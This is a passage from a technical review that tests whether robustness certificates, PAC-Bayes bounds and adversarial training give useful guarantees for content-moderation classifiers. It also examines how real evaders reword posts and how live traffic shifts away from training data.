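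where $\|W_k\|$ is the most by which layer $k$ can stretch a vector. If an evader moves a post by a distance $t$, the output of the first layer moves by at most $\|W_1\|t$, that of the second by at most $\|W_2\|\|W_1\|t$, and so on.

Ten layers of norm 2 multiply the radius by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A radius of 0.001 then adds 1.024 to the bound on the hinge loss, and a radius of 0.05 adds about 51. A classifier whose weights are all zero has a hinge loss of only 1.

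Shrinking the weights does not help, because the bound is small only if the scores are large relative to the product of the norms. Halving every matrix in a ReLU network without offsets reduces the product to 1, but it also reduces a post's score from 5 to 0.005, which gives a hinge loss of almost 1.

The product of the layers' norms can also greatly overestimate how much a network stretches its inputs. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two features and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 2, but together they return every positive input unchanged. Five such pairs in sequence have a norm product of 1,024, although the whole network never increases the distance between two inputs.

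*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the fixed stretching factor with a curve. Chu first finds the largest increase in loss that an adversary can cause by moving any single training post a distance $t$. The lowest concave curve above this function, evaluated at $t=\eta$, limits how far the worst-case loss can exceed the training loss. The loss does not have to be differentiable or have a Lipschitz constant. For a deep network, engineers can bound the curve of each layer and combine the results.

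How much this helps depends on the activation. The output of tanh lies between $-1$ and 1, and when its input changes by at most $t$, its output changes by at most $2\tanh(t/2)$. For ten layers of norm 2 in the maximum norm, each followed by tanh, a radius of 0.05 gives a bound of 1.9 on the change in score instead of 51. But the final score lies between $-1$ and 1, so no alteration could change it by more than 2. With ReLU, the output can change by as much as the input, so the bound is 51 again.

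Chu's method also applies directly to the error count. For the earlier classifier with a worst-case error of 13% at a radius of 0.05, the concave curve also gives 13%. However, the curve depends on the most vulnerable post in the sample. If one correctly classified post out of a million lies 0.05 from the boundary, the bound rises to 100%, while the true worst case barely changes. Covering new data also requires a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$, which was too large to be useful in 100 dimensions.

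### Approximate attacks and approximate minima

Adversarial training alternates between an attack, which searches for the alteration of each example that raises the loss most, and a gradient step, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, takes a few steps in the direction that increases the loss and can miss the worst alteration.

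In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of attack changes the measured robust error. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels out of 255. A ten-step attack gave a robust test error of 54.8%. With the same training method, AutoAttack, a combination of four stronger attacks, gave 58.4%, which is still only a lower limit on the true robust error.

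The Rademacher and Wasserstein bounds hold for all weights in a class at once, so they remain valid however badly training minimises the loss. But they require the true worst-case loss on the training sample, so if the attack underestimates that loss, the computed bound is too low by the same amount. By contrast, the proof for bagging robust minimisers fails if the minimiser is inexact, and Birrell and Shen's guarantee for the trained classifier also assumes an exact minimum.

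### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is the late rise in robust test error already seen on CIFAR-10. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter drew attention to it in 2020. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the 2020 findings, it begins shortly after engineers first reduce the training step size. Explicit regularisation and data augmentation, the usual remedies for overfitting, did no better than stopping training early.

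*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports training and test errors for a similar network on CIFAR-10 after standard adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the robust error was 37.7% on the training pictures and 47.2% on the test pictures. The gap of 9.6 points is large compared with the sampling error of a test on 10,000 pictures.

Liu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the difference between the training sample and the distribution it came from. They also found robust overfitting in an existing Wasserstein training method, and concluded that its Wasserstein ball did not account for this difference. Their remedy lets the adversary reweight the training examples after moving them within a Wasserstein ball. The reweighting is limited by a bound $\gamma$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. In practice, the program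 attacks each picture and then gives more weight to those with the highest losses.

| Data and network | Training method | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error after 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | With reweighting | 48.1% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Standard adversarial | 44.4% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | With reweighting | 46.1% | 48.7% |
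| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 70.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | With reweighting | 71.1% | 76.9% |

Reweighting reduces the later rise in error, but standard training stopped at its best point has the lowest error in all three settings. Liu and colleagues found that point using the test pictures, so the best figures are slightly optimistic. A platform would need separate labelled posts to decide when to stop training. For 10,000 such posts and a choice among 200 versions, the held-out bound has a margin of 2.0 percentage points at 95% confidence.

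Liu and colleagues also prove that their training loss, calculated with an extra movement budget $\sigma$, is an upper bound on the robust loss for new data. With the Wasserstein distance of order 1, the probability that this holds is at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\left(\frac4r\right)^{N_r},\qquad r=\frac{\sigma}{D+1},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two possible examples and $N_r$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover all possible examples. They acknowledge that $N_r$ grows exponentially with the dimension, but argue that it is manageable because pictures in CIFAR-10 vary in only about 26 independent ways.

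We can check this with their experimental settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and they used $\gamma=0.1$. With $\sigma=8/255$ and $D=1$, the probability is positive only if $N_r$ is below about 900. Covering a 26-dimensional cube of side 1 takes $32^{26}$ (about $10^{39}$) balls of that radius. Even if two balls in each direction were enough, the total would be 67 million. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these networks, and the evidence for the method is experimental.

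### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds loosen as training moves the weights away from the prior, a distribution that the theorist chooses in advance. The theorist adds random noise to the trained weights and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ between the resulting distribution and the prior. The divergence is small if the network tolerates a lot of noise and its weights have moved little.

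To get a bound for the trained network without noise, the theorist requires a margin $\mu$. A training post counts as correct only if the score of its correct label leads every other score by more than $\mu$ under every permitted alteration. Let $\widehat R_\mu$ be the share of training posts that fail this test. If, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score on every possible input by less than $\mu/4$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

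$$R_U(f;P)\ \le\ \widehat R_\mu(f)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}} .$$

Jin and colleagues quote this inequality for ordinary error, but the argument also holds for robust error because the noise condition already covers altered inputs. For 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is below 1 only if $\mathrm{KL}$ is below about 3,100. If a network has ten million weights and the noise has the same standard deviation for each, keeping the term below 1 means that training can move a typical weight at most a fortieth of that standard deviation from the centre of the prior.

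In a deep network the tolerable noise is itself small, because later layers amplify the noise in earlier ones. This brings back the product of norms. Jin and colleagues compare their result with two earlier robust bounds, one by Farnia and colleagues and a tighter one by Xiao and colleagues. For $K$ hidden layers with $H$ units each, inputs of Euclidean length at most $B$ and a Euclidean budget $\rho$, the bound of Xiao and colleagues adds to $\widehat R_\mu$ a term of order

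$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\rho)^2K^2H\ln(KH)\,\Phi+\ln(Kn/\delta)}{\mu^2n}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{k}\|W_k\|^2\sum_{k}\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|^2},$$

where $\|W_k\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer $k$.

Each of the three bounds leaves a constant unspecified, so none has a definite value, but we can get a sense of their scale by setting the constants to 1. We assume ten layers of norm 2 with 100 units each, a million posts, $B=1$, a negligible $\rho$, and the smallest possible value, 1, for each ratio in $\Phi$.

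- With a margin of 1, the term of Xiao and colleagues is about 850, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.
- With a margin of 1,024, about as large as these norms allow, it is 0.83. A useful bound would need every post to have nearly the largest possible lead, or far more data.
- The bound of Farnia and colleagues contains a further factor that depends on the attack. If the budget is a tenth of the smallest gradient of the loss, this factor is about 210,000.

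The bound in *S2O* allows the noise in different weights to be correlated, whereas the earlier proofs assumed independence. Correlation enlarges the bound, so Jin and colleagues add a penalty that reduces correlation. The bound still contains the product of squared norms, and removing all correlation would not bring the bound below 1 in this example.

The penalty nevertheless improved robustness in experiments, though it increased training time by about a fifth. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10 for three strengths of the penalty.

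| Strength | Robust training error (20-step attack) | Robust test error (20-step attack) | Gap in points | Robust test error (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.7% | 47.2% | 9.6 | 52.9% |
| 0.1 | 38.5% | 44.9% | 6.4 | 51.7% |
| 0.3 | 40.6% | 45.8% | 5.1 | 53.5% |

The network with the smallest gap does not have the lowest error. At a penalty strength of 0.3, about two thirds of the reduction in the gap comes from a worse fit to the training images, and the network does slightly worse against AutoAttack than one trained without the penalty. A method can therefore narrow the robust generalisation gap without making the classifier more robust.

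### When a lower loss means more errors

Even a tight bound on robust loss may say little about robust error. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, a paper first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026, ask which losses rank classifiers in the same order as robust error. Their adversary may choose any distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the sample, with labels fixed. Theorem 1 proves that the two rankings agree for every sample, radius and pair of classifiers exactly when the loss has the form

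$$L(x,y)=b_y+a\,\mathbb 1\{f(x)\ne y\},\qquad a>0 .$$

This is the error count multiplied by a constant, plus a term that depends only on the label. Cross-entropy and hinge loss do not have this form, because they can also fall when a correct classifier becomes more confident.

Theorem 2 proves that the disagreement can be almost total. For example, suppose classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 49.9% on 99 of 100 posts and 99.9% on the remaining one, while classifier B gives the correct label 50.1% on every post. No permitted alteration changes these probabilities. A has a robust error of 99% and an average cross-entropy of 0.688. B makes no errors, but its cross-entropy is 0.691, so a program that minimises the robust loss selects A over B.

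A sufficiently low loss still guarantees a low error. Every misclassified post has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2\approx0.693$, so an average robust loss of 0.07 allows a robust error of at most about 10%. In the example, both classifiers have losses close to 0.69, so the resulting bounds are above 99%. The mismatch is therefore most serious when robust loss stays high, as it must for the CIFAR-10 networks above, because they misclassify more than a third of their training pictures under attack.

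Le and colleagues looked for the mismatch in trained networks by comparing one ResNet-18 with eight others on CIFAR-10. For each of the three orders of Wasserstein distance they tried, at least one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 on the full test set. For each of the eight pairs, they then chose a single picture on which the network with the lower cross-entropy had an error of 1 and the other had an error of 0. Because they selected these pictures to produce the mismatch, the examples show that it can occur in real networks but not how often. The comparison on the full test set is better evidence of a practical problem, although it relies on attacks that may miss the worst case.

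Their attacks also set a lower limit on any Wasserstein certificate for the error rate. The ResNet-18 misclassified 15.4% of unaltered test pictures. Its error is at least 44.5% if each picture may move by up to 8 levels out of 255, at least 74.8% if that limit applies to the root mean square of the movements, and at least 87.1% if it applies to their average. The last two figures are higher because the adversary can leave some pictures alone and move others further. Even an exact calculation over the Wasserstein ball of order 1, which limits the average movement, would therefore give a bound above 87% at this radius.

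### Distance from the boundary and the size of the network

Classical capacity bounds get worse as a network gains parameters. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a bound in which distance from the decision boundary can compensate for size. They define the stability $S$ of a classifier as the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different decision. For a finite class containing $e^p$ classifiers, where $p$ roughly corresponds to the number of parameters, and under mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions, the main term of their bound on Rademacher complexity is of order

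$$\frac1S\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}} .$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. The result assumes that any function of the data that changes slowly is close to its average for most inputs, as happens with normally distributed features in high dimensions.

The bound also implies that small networks cannot be both stable and well fitted to noisy data. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that every classifier in the class has some error on new data, and a network's training error is clearly below that level. Then, with high probability, the network's stability is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. To keep the stability from shrinking as $d$ grows, the network needs about $nd$ parameters, which is about 150 million for CIFAR-10 and about a billion for a moderation model trained on a million posts with 1,000 features.

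von Berg and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 until they labelled at least 99% of the training pictures correctly. Stability and test accuracy both rose with width, while standard weight norms did not follow test accuracy nearly as well. These results weaken the case for using norm products to compare networks. But the networks on CIFAR-10 reached only about 50% test accuracy, and the distances came from attacks, which can overestimate how far away the boundary is.

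The theorem does not provide the guarantee a platform wants. It bounds ordinary error, its constants are unspecified, and von Berg and colleagues leave open whether it gives useless values, as other bounds of this type do. Stability is also an average. If half of all posts lie 2 units from the boundary and the other half lie almost on it, the stability is about 1, but tiny alterations can change the classifier's decision on half of the posts. The proof shows that size is necessary for stability under its assumptions, not that a large network will be stable.

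### A test on a moderation model

A direct comparison could settle how useful these theorems are for moderation. Engineers would take a network that already filters posts, fix an edit budget, and calculate a bound on robust error from its training posts with every constant included. On a fresh labelled sample, the held-out bound would give an upper limit on the true robust error, and strong attacks would give a lower limit. The theorem would be informative if its bound were well below 100% and close to the range between these limits. Repeating the test on several networks would show whether the bound ranks them correctly.

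PAC-Bayes may be the best place to start, because engineers often build text classifiers by adapting a pretrained language model. If the pretraining data did not include the platform's labelled posts, the prior can be centred on the pretrained weights, so that the divergence measures only the change made during adaptation.

In the simplest case, engineers freeze the pretrained network and train one final layer of 1,000 weights, starting from zero, on feature vectors of length at most 1. The frozen layers carry no noise, so the product of their norms does not enter the last term of the PAC-Bayes inequality. If the required margin is half the length of the weight vector, the divergence is about 8,000. With $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 36 percentage points for a million posts and 11 for ten million. The engineers would have to add to this term the share of training posts that fail the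 margin test under some permitted alteration. They can bound that share only with a certificate for each post.

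## Do evaders of moderation keep to a budget?

A certificate for a post covers only the alterations in its perturbation set. A user who rewords a removed post does not know the budget and has no reason to keep to it. In practice, the user is limited by the need to keep the message understandable to readers. A budget therefore suits moderation only if the perturbation set contains most alterations that preserve the message and few that change what the post means.

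### Edit distance and meaning

HateCheck, a collection of tests for hate-speech classifiers, includes harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. VentureBeat's *Researchers find machine learning models still struggle to detect hate speech* gives the example of "I absolutely adore women" and "I absolutely loathe women". If the budget allows one word to be changed, each sentence is in the other's perturbation set.

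A rewrite can change most of a message's words and still keep its meaning. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which other researchers turned a five-word threat into a nine-word sentence about heaven. Readers still recognise the threat, but the classifier missed it. The rewrite keeps only three of the original words and takes six edits, while the median budget that *CERT-ED* certified for news items and film reviews was two.

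Five edits can turn any five-word post into any other, so a classifier that removes some five-word posts and allows others has a robust error on every five-word post.

Robust error assumes that an altered post keeps its original label, so one-word changes that reverse the correct label undermine a guarantee. Let $\nu$ be the share of posts for which some alteration within the budget changes the correct label. A classifier that labelled every possible text correctly would have a robust error of $\nu$. If a classifier's robust error is $R$, then for at least $\nu-R$ of posts it gives the same label to every text within the budget, including at least one that should have a different label. With $\nu=30\%$ and $R=13\%$, that is at least 17% of posts.

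Reversals also rule out the faster bagging rate of order $d/n$, which requires a classifier in the class with no robust error. No such classifier exists at a budget of one word if both sentences about women occur in the traffic.

Full rewrites exceed the perturbation budget, so the guarantee does not cover them. Suppose a held-out test bounds the robust error on violating posts at 14.5%, but 30% of violating posts arrive in a form outside their perturbation set. The classifier may miss all of these, so the bound on live error rises to 14.5% + 30% = 44.5%, even if traffic has not otherwise changed.

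In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) measured how often automatic attacks change the meaning of toxic comments. They ran 25 attack methods, most of them with limits meant to preserve meaning, and collected 936,742 altered comments that a toxicity classifier accepted as benign. Human reviewers judged about 88.5% of a random sample still toxic, so the classifier was right to accept roughly one in nine, including one in which "incompetent idiots" had become "capable geeks".

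### The case against small norm budgets

For images, the usual budget limits a norm of the change in pixel values. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this budget assumed in well over fifty papers on defences, many of which cited security as their motive. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing example.

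Their examples from moderation show what evaders need to preserve. Someone harassing a person with a compromising picture must keep that person recognisable, but need not hide that the picture has been altered. People watching an illegal stream of a boxing match will put up with obvious changes to the video. A troll who wants any objectionable picture on the site can choose which one to submit. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Links raise a similar difficulty, because the violation is often on the linked page, which a count of edits to the post does not cover.

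Norms are also a poor measure of visual similarity. Rotating a picture slightly or moving it sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but is usually a large change as measured by a norm.

Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known defence for classifiers of handwritten digits that had withstood many attacks within its budget. When they visibly changed the background but left the digit readable, the defence failed on every image. Another visible change, which required no knowledge of the network, succeeded after a median of six attempts.

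### Evidence on real evaders

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines pages that attackers had put online. A security company supplied data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which were passed to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked closely at a small number of the others and found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

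This weakens the case for a bound with a small budget. A page unlike every training example is probably not a slightly altered copy of one, so most of these pages would count towards $\beta$ or $\tau$ in the bound on live error. However, the sample contains only pages the detector classified with low confidence, so it leaves out any that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues also found no incident in a public database in which attackers computed gradients, but concede that they cannot prove attackers never do so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, for network intrusion, that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks.

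*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people alter words in the same ways as attack programs. The study used three programs to alter a list of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the results in 34 million comments on news sites. Of the 152,000 altered words from the most realistic program, 7.1% occurred in the comments, compared with less than 0.3% for each of the other two. In a separate test with five offensive words, 51.6% of the most realistic program's alterations had each been written by at least 50 different Reddit users.

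A perturbation set built from such programs therefore contains many alterations that people rarely or never make, and robust error counts a post as misclassified if any one of them fools the classifier. The set also omits some human alterations, since Le and colleagues found that people follow no fixed rules and often rely on context. But these percentages count different spellings, and a few common ones may account for most real evasion.

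*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) introduces a data set of altered toxic words that people wrote online and human reviewers checked. It reports that these alterations differ in character from the algorithmic ones in earlier data sets. A classifier that does well against algorithmic alterations may therefore do worse against those that users write.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

Defending against attacks within a budget may be worthwhile even if many evaders exceed it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that a defence against attackers with limited knowledge has value because such attackers are more common. If the easy methods stop working, some evaders will give up and others will have to work harder. The harder methods probably take less effort now than when these studies were done, though, because anyone can ask a language model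 to rewrite a whole post.

In some settings there is a good reason to assume a budget. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measured how much a spammer alters an email by the number of words changed. Spammers want to change few words, because changing too many makes the message unreadable. The researchers trained linear filters on emails described by the presence or absence of 200 words, then let a simulated spammer with full knowledge of the filter change more and more of these words.

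All the filters got worse as the number of changes grew, but the one that penalised the largest absolute weight declined most slowly. This penalty is the dual of the norm that counts the spammer's changes. If ten words each have a weight of 2, changing five of them can lower a message's score by 10. If the same total weight is spread evenly over 200 words, five changes lower the score by at most 0.5.

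Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier Detoxify on known kinds of alteration. The share of altered toxic comments in their test set that got past it fell from 54% to 23%. But the classifier also flagged more of the harmless comments that the attack methods had altered to look toxic, 23% instead of 1.6%. Adding a balanced number of altered harmless comments to the training data reduced this to 4%, while the share of toxic comments that got through stayed at 23%.

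A fixed budget also lets researchers compare defences. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a measurable goal encouraged follow-up work, but object that the best solutions optimise the chosen norm directly and seem not to carry over to other kinds of attack. They also note that the researchers who introduced the norm budget meant it as a toy problem. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* is more favourable to the field. Its survey of 271 practitioners indicates that all six of the most studied kinds of attack are relevant in practice, although researchers often assume that attackers have more access than they really have.

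Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, partly disagrees with it. He argues that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He also argues that engineers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robust accuracy according to how often they expect attacks. He cites a published comparison in which a defended image classifier was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers of the assumed kind.

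If 0.5% of a platform's posts break the rules, evasive posts cannot reach 7.1% of traffic. With the same trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy, the defence would be worthwhile only if an error on an evasive post mattered at least 15 times as much as an ordinary error. That is quite plausible for serious violations.

### Using meaning instead of distance

Instead of a budget, Chai and colleagues assume that an evasive post means the same as the original, and that the detector caught the original and performs well on varied wordings. Their system uses a language model to write several versions of each incoming post with the same meaning. It runs several detectors on all the versions and combines the scores, giving more weight to detectors expected to be reliable. They prove a lower limit on the probability of correct detection, and this limit rises with the number of versions.

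They tested the system on hate speech, rumours and extremist content, and report that it was more accurate under attack than earlier methods. Their review of previous experiments shows why they wanted to cover several kinds of alteration at once. Changes to characters reduced one hate-speech classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. Attacks on whole sentences succeeded 15.7% of the time in one study and 90.7% in another, although the two studies used different classifiers and data.

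The proof depends on how well the assumptions hold. If the language model misses a euphemism, all its versions may lose the harmful meaning, and generating more won't help. The second assumption also excludes a troll who looks for a post that the detector already misses.

A post that uses a euphemism can be word for word identical to an innocent one. If the two deserve different labels, a classifier that sees only the words must get one of them wrong, even when the perturbation budget is zero.

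*Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) addresses euphemism and disguise in advertisements and toxic comments. Its system uses agreement among several language models to identify the passage that makes a text break the rules. It rewrites only that passage so that the text complies, checks that the label has changed, and adds the result to the training data as an allowed example. This raised the area under the precision–recall curve, a summary of precision at every level of recall, by up to 6.3 points. The best proportion of rewritten examples depended on the task.

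This training teaches the classifier to change its decision after a small edit, whereas adversarial training with an edit budget teaches it to keep the same decision. If the violating passage is two words long, a classifier robust to two edits must still remove the compliant version. The improvement is evidence that moderation classifiers need to respond to some small edits, although precision and recall on these data do not measure robust error.

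### Choosing the post and trying again

Even if every evader kept to the budget, robust error would not be an evader's chance of success. Gilmer and colleagues stress that it is an average over random inputs, whereas an evader can choose which post to submit and can try again. Suppose the robust error on violating posts is 5%, and an evader draws such posts at random and always finds a successful alteration if one exists. The probability of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

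$$1-0.95^k,$$

which is 51% for 14 attempts and 90% for 45. Reducing the robust error to 0.5% raises the number of attempts needed for an even chance from 14 to 139.

The attempts are independent only if each starts from a new post. If no alteration within the budget gets a post past the classifier, an evader who keeps to the budget will fail however often they reword that post. A low robust error therefore hinders people who need to publish one particular message much more than those who only want some scam or insult to appear. Once one version gets through, others can copy it.

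An evader may not need to alter anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary example and hopes that the classifier gets it wrong. Defences that raise the error rate on unaltered examples make this attack easier. On film reviews, *CERT-ED* raised that rate from 6.5% to 11.7%. If a filter's error rate on violating posts rose from 6.5% to 11.7% too, an evader submitting random unaltered posts would need six attempts instead of eleven to have at least an even chance of getting one through.

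Platforms can limit the number of attempts. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers, the first of which block attacks at scale. Evaders have to pass every layer, and the system does not return its decision immediately. If an account gets only three attempts, the chance of success at 5% robust error is 14%, though an evader with many accounts gets more attempts. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both teams relied on their own expertise, but a strict limit on attempts would have stopped them.

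### The cost of a larger budget

Engineers could enlarge the perturbation set until it covers most real evasions, but beyond some size no classifier can do well. If a violating post and an allowed post can be altered into the same text, any classifier must misjudge that text for one of the two. With a budget of $r$ edits, this happens whenever the two posts are at most $2r$ edits apart. If a sample of 1,000 posts contains 60 such pairs, with no post in more than one pair, every classifier has a robust error of at least 6% on the sample.

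*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) shows how to calculate such limits from a finite sample by solving a convex optimisation problem. The limits hold for every classifier and cover cross-entropy as well as the error count. Each of the 60 pairs adds at least $2\ln2\approx1.39$ to the total robust cross-entropy, so the average cannot fall below 0.083. If the training loss is close to the limit, an engineer knows that the budget is keeping it high and that a larger network would not help much.

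On average, the minimum for a sample is no higher than the minimum for $P$, because the best classifier for a sample can exploit chance features of that sample. A small sample may contain very few conflicting pairs even if the budget is far too large for live traffic.

For small budgets and continuous features, the cost can be modest. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the classifier with the lowest ordinary error with the one that has the lowest robust error. Let $A_0$ and $A_\rho$ be the sets of posts that these two classifiers remove, where $\rho$ is the budget. For budgets up to 1, Theorem 2.3 states that

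$$d(A_\rho,A_0)\le C_0\sqrt\rho,\qquad\text{or}\quad d(A_\rho,A_0)\le C_1\rho\ \text{ if the boundary of }A_0\text{ is smooth}.$$

The distance $d$ is the furthest that any post in one set lies from the other set, within a bounded region. The theorem assumes that the boundary of $A_0$ is not too jagged and that one label soon becomes clearly more common than the other as you move away from that boundary. Quadrupling the budget doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

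In a simple example, each post has a single feature, a scam score between 0 and 1. Half of all posts are allowed, with scores spread evenly, and half are violating, with a density proportional to the score. The best ordinary classifier removes posts that score above 0.5 and has an error of 37.5%. With a budget of 0.1, the best robust classifier lowers the threshold to 0.4, which raises the ordinary error only slightly, to 38%. Above a budget of 0.125, however, every threshold has a robust error of more than 50%. The best robust classifier then gives all posts the same label, and its ordinary error jumps to 50%. The theorem does not specify its constants, so an engineer cannot use it to predict where such a jump will occur.

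Morris and colleagues consider all possible classifiers, and attribute some earlier, more pessimistic results to classes of classifier that were too simple. Finding the robust classifier from data is much harder, and their result for finite samples requires on the order of $\rho^{-Cd}$ posts, where $\rho$ is the budget, $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With $C=2$, ten features and a budget of 0.1, that is about $10^{20}$ posts. The theorem also does not apply to word edits, which cannot be made arbitrarily small. For text, counting conflicting pairs gives a more direct estimate of the accuracy lost by requiring robustness.

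### Measuring real evasions

A platform would need to know how large real evasions are to choose a sensible budget. It could sample removed posts whose authors soon posted again, and ask reviewers to match each new version with the original. For each pair, the reviewers would record the number of edits and whether the new version still broke the rules. With 10,000 independent pairs, the platform could estimate the share of evasions that use more than $r$ edits, for all values of $r$ at once, to within about 1.6 percentage points at 99% confidence.

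For each budget, the platform could then add the share of evasions that exceed it to the robust error, which gives an upper bound on how often such evasions succeed. Suppose robust error on the original violating posts is 15% at two edits, 25% at six and 45% at twelve, and that 40%, 15% and 5% of evasions exceed these budgets. The sums are 55%, 40% and 50%, so six edits gives the lowest of the three bounds. If half of all evasions were complete rewrites, the bound would be at least 50% at any budget of a few edits.

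Le and colleagues counted altered words rather than edits per post, so their counts cannot supply these figures. Matched pairs would also miss evasions that nobody noticed and posts written from scratch. The platform would have to repeat the measurement after deploying a robust filter, because evaders whose small edits no longer worked might start making larger ones.

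## Does deployed traffic stay close to the training data?

A guarantee can fail even if every evader stays within the budget, because the live distribution $Q$ may differ from the training distribution $P$. This can happen because of new topics and slang, a change in the share of violating posts, a new policy that changes the correct labels, or users who adapt to the classifier.

### Which changes a Wasserstein ball can cover

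A Wasserstein ball with fixed labels contains every distribution an adversary can produce by moving posts a limited average distance without changing their labels.

| Change | Example | Can the ball contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| New topics and slang | Scammers write "airdrop" instead of "giveaway" | Yes, if the average movement is small |
| Different share of violating posts | A scam wave doubles the share from 0.1% to 0.2% | No |
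| New policy | The platform allows an insult that it used to remove | No |
| Response to the classifier | Users drop the words that the filter penalises | Yes, if the average movement stays within the radius |

For new slang, the ball is more useful than the term $\tau$ in the bound on live error. If every post gained one new word, $P$ and $Q$ would have no posts in common and $\tau$ would be 1, even though each post would have changed by only one edit.

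But an average over all traffic can hide a change in the violating posts. Suppose 0.1% of posts are violating, each moves a distance of 1, far enough to get past the filter, and allowed posts don't move. The average shift is only 0.001, yet the filter misses every violating post. Separate balls for violating and allowed posts avoid this problem. They also help when the share of violating posts changes, because the platform can weight the two bounds by the new shares.

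### A bound for shifted traffic

Suppose the loss changes by at most 3 for each unit of distance that a post moves. If posts move by 0.1 on average and keep their labels, the expected loss rises by at most $3\times0.1=0.3$. For hinge loss, this adds 30 percentage points to the bound on the error rate.

Training against a Wasserstein ball may reduce the increase. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the loss on a particular shifted distribution $Q$. They assume that the examples lie in a bounded space and that the losses are bounded and change by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Let $J_P$ be the lowest expected loss that any classifier in the class achieves on $P$, and let $\hat w$ be the classifier that training with radius $\eta$ selects. With high probability, their Theorem 1 implies

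$$\mathbb E_Q[L_{\hat w}]\ \le\ J_P+K\inf_{P':\,W(P',P)\le\eta}W(P',Q)+\Lambda_\eta+\text{sampling error}.$$

The infimum is the distance from $Q$ to the ball around $P$. It shrinks as the radius grows and is zero once the ball contains $Q$. The penalty $\Lambda_\eta$ is the most that the expected loss of the best classifier for $P$ can rise within the ball, so it grows with the radius. The sampling error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ and does not depend on the radius.

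To illustrate the trade-off, suppose again that $K=3$ and the shift is 0.1. Suppose also that the best classifier for $P$ is less sensitive than others in the class, with a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance.

| Radius | Shift term | Penalty, at most | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

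The best radius in this example equals the size of the shift, and a radius three times as large gives no better bound than ordinary training. If the best classifier's loss also changed by 3 per unit, the penalty could cancel the whole gain. This happens in a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, where robust training selects the same decision as ordinary training for every radius below 1, and the loss on shifted data rises by the full amount.

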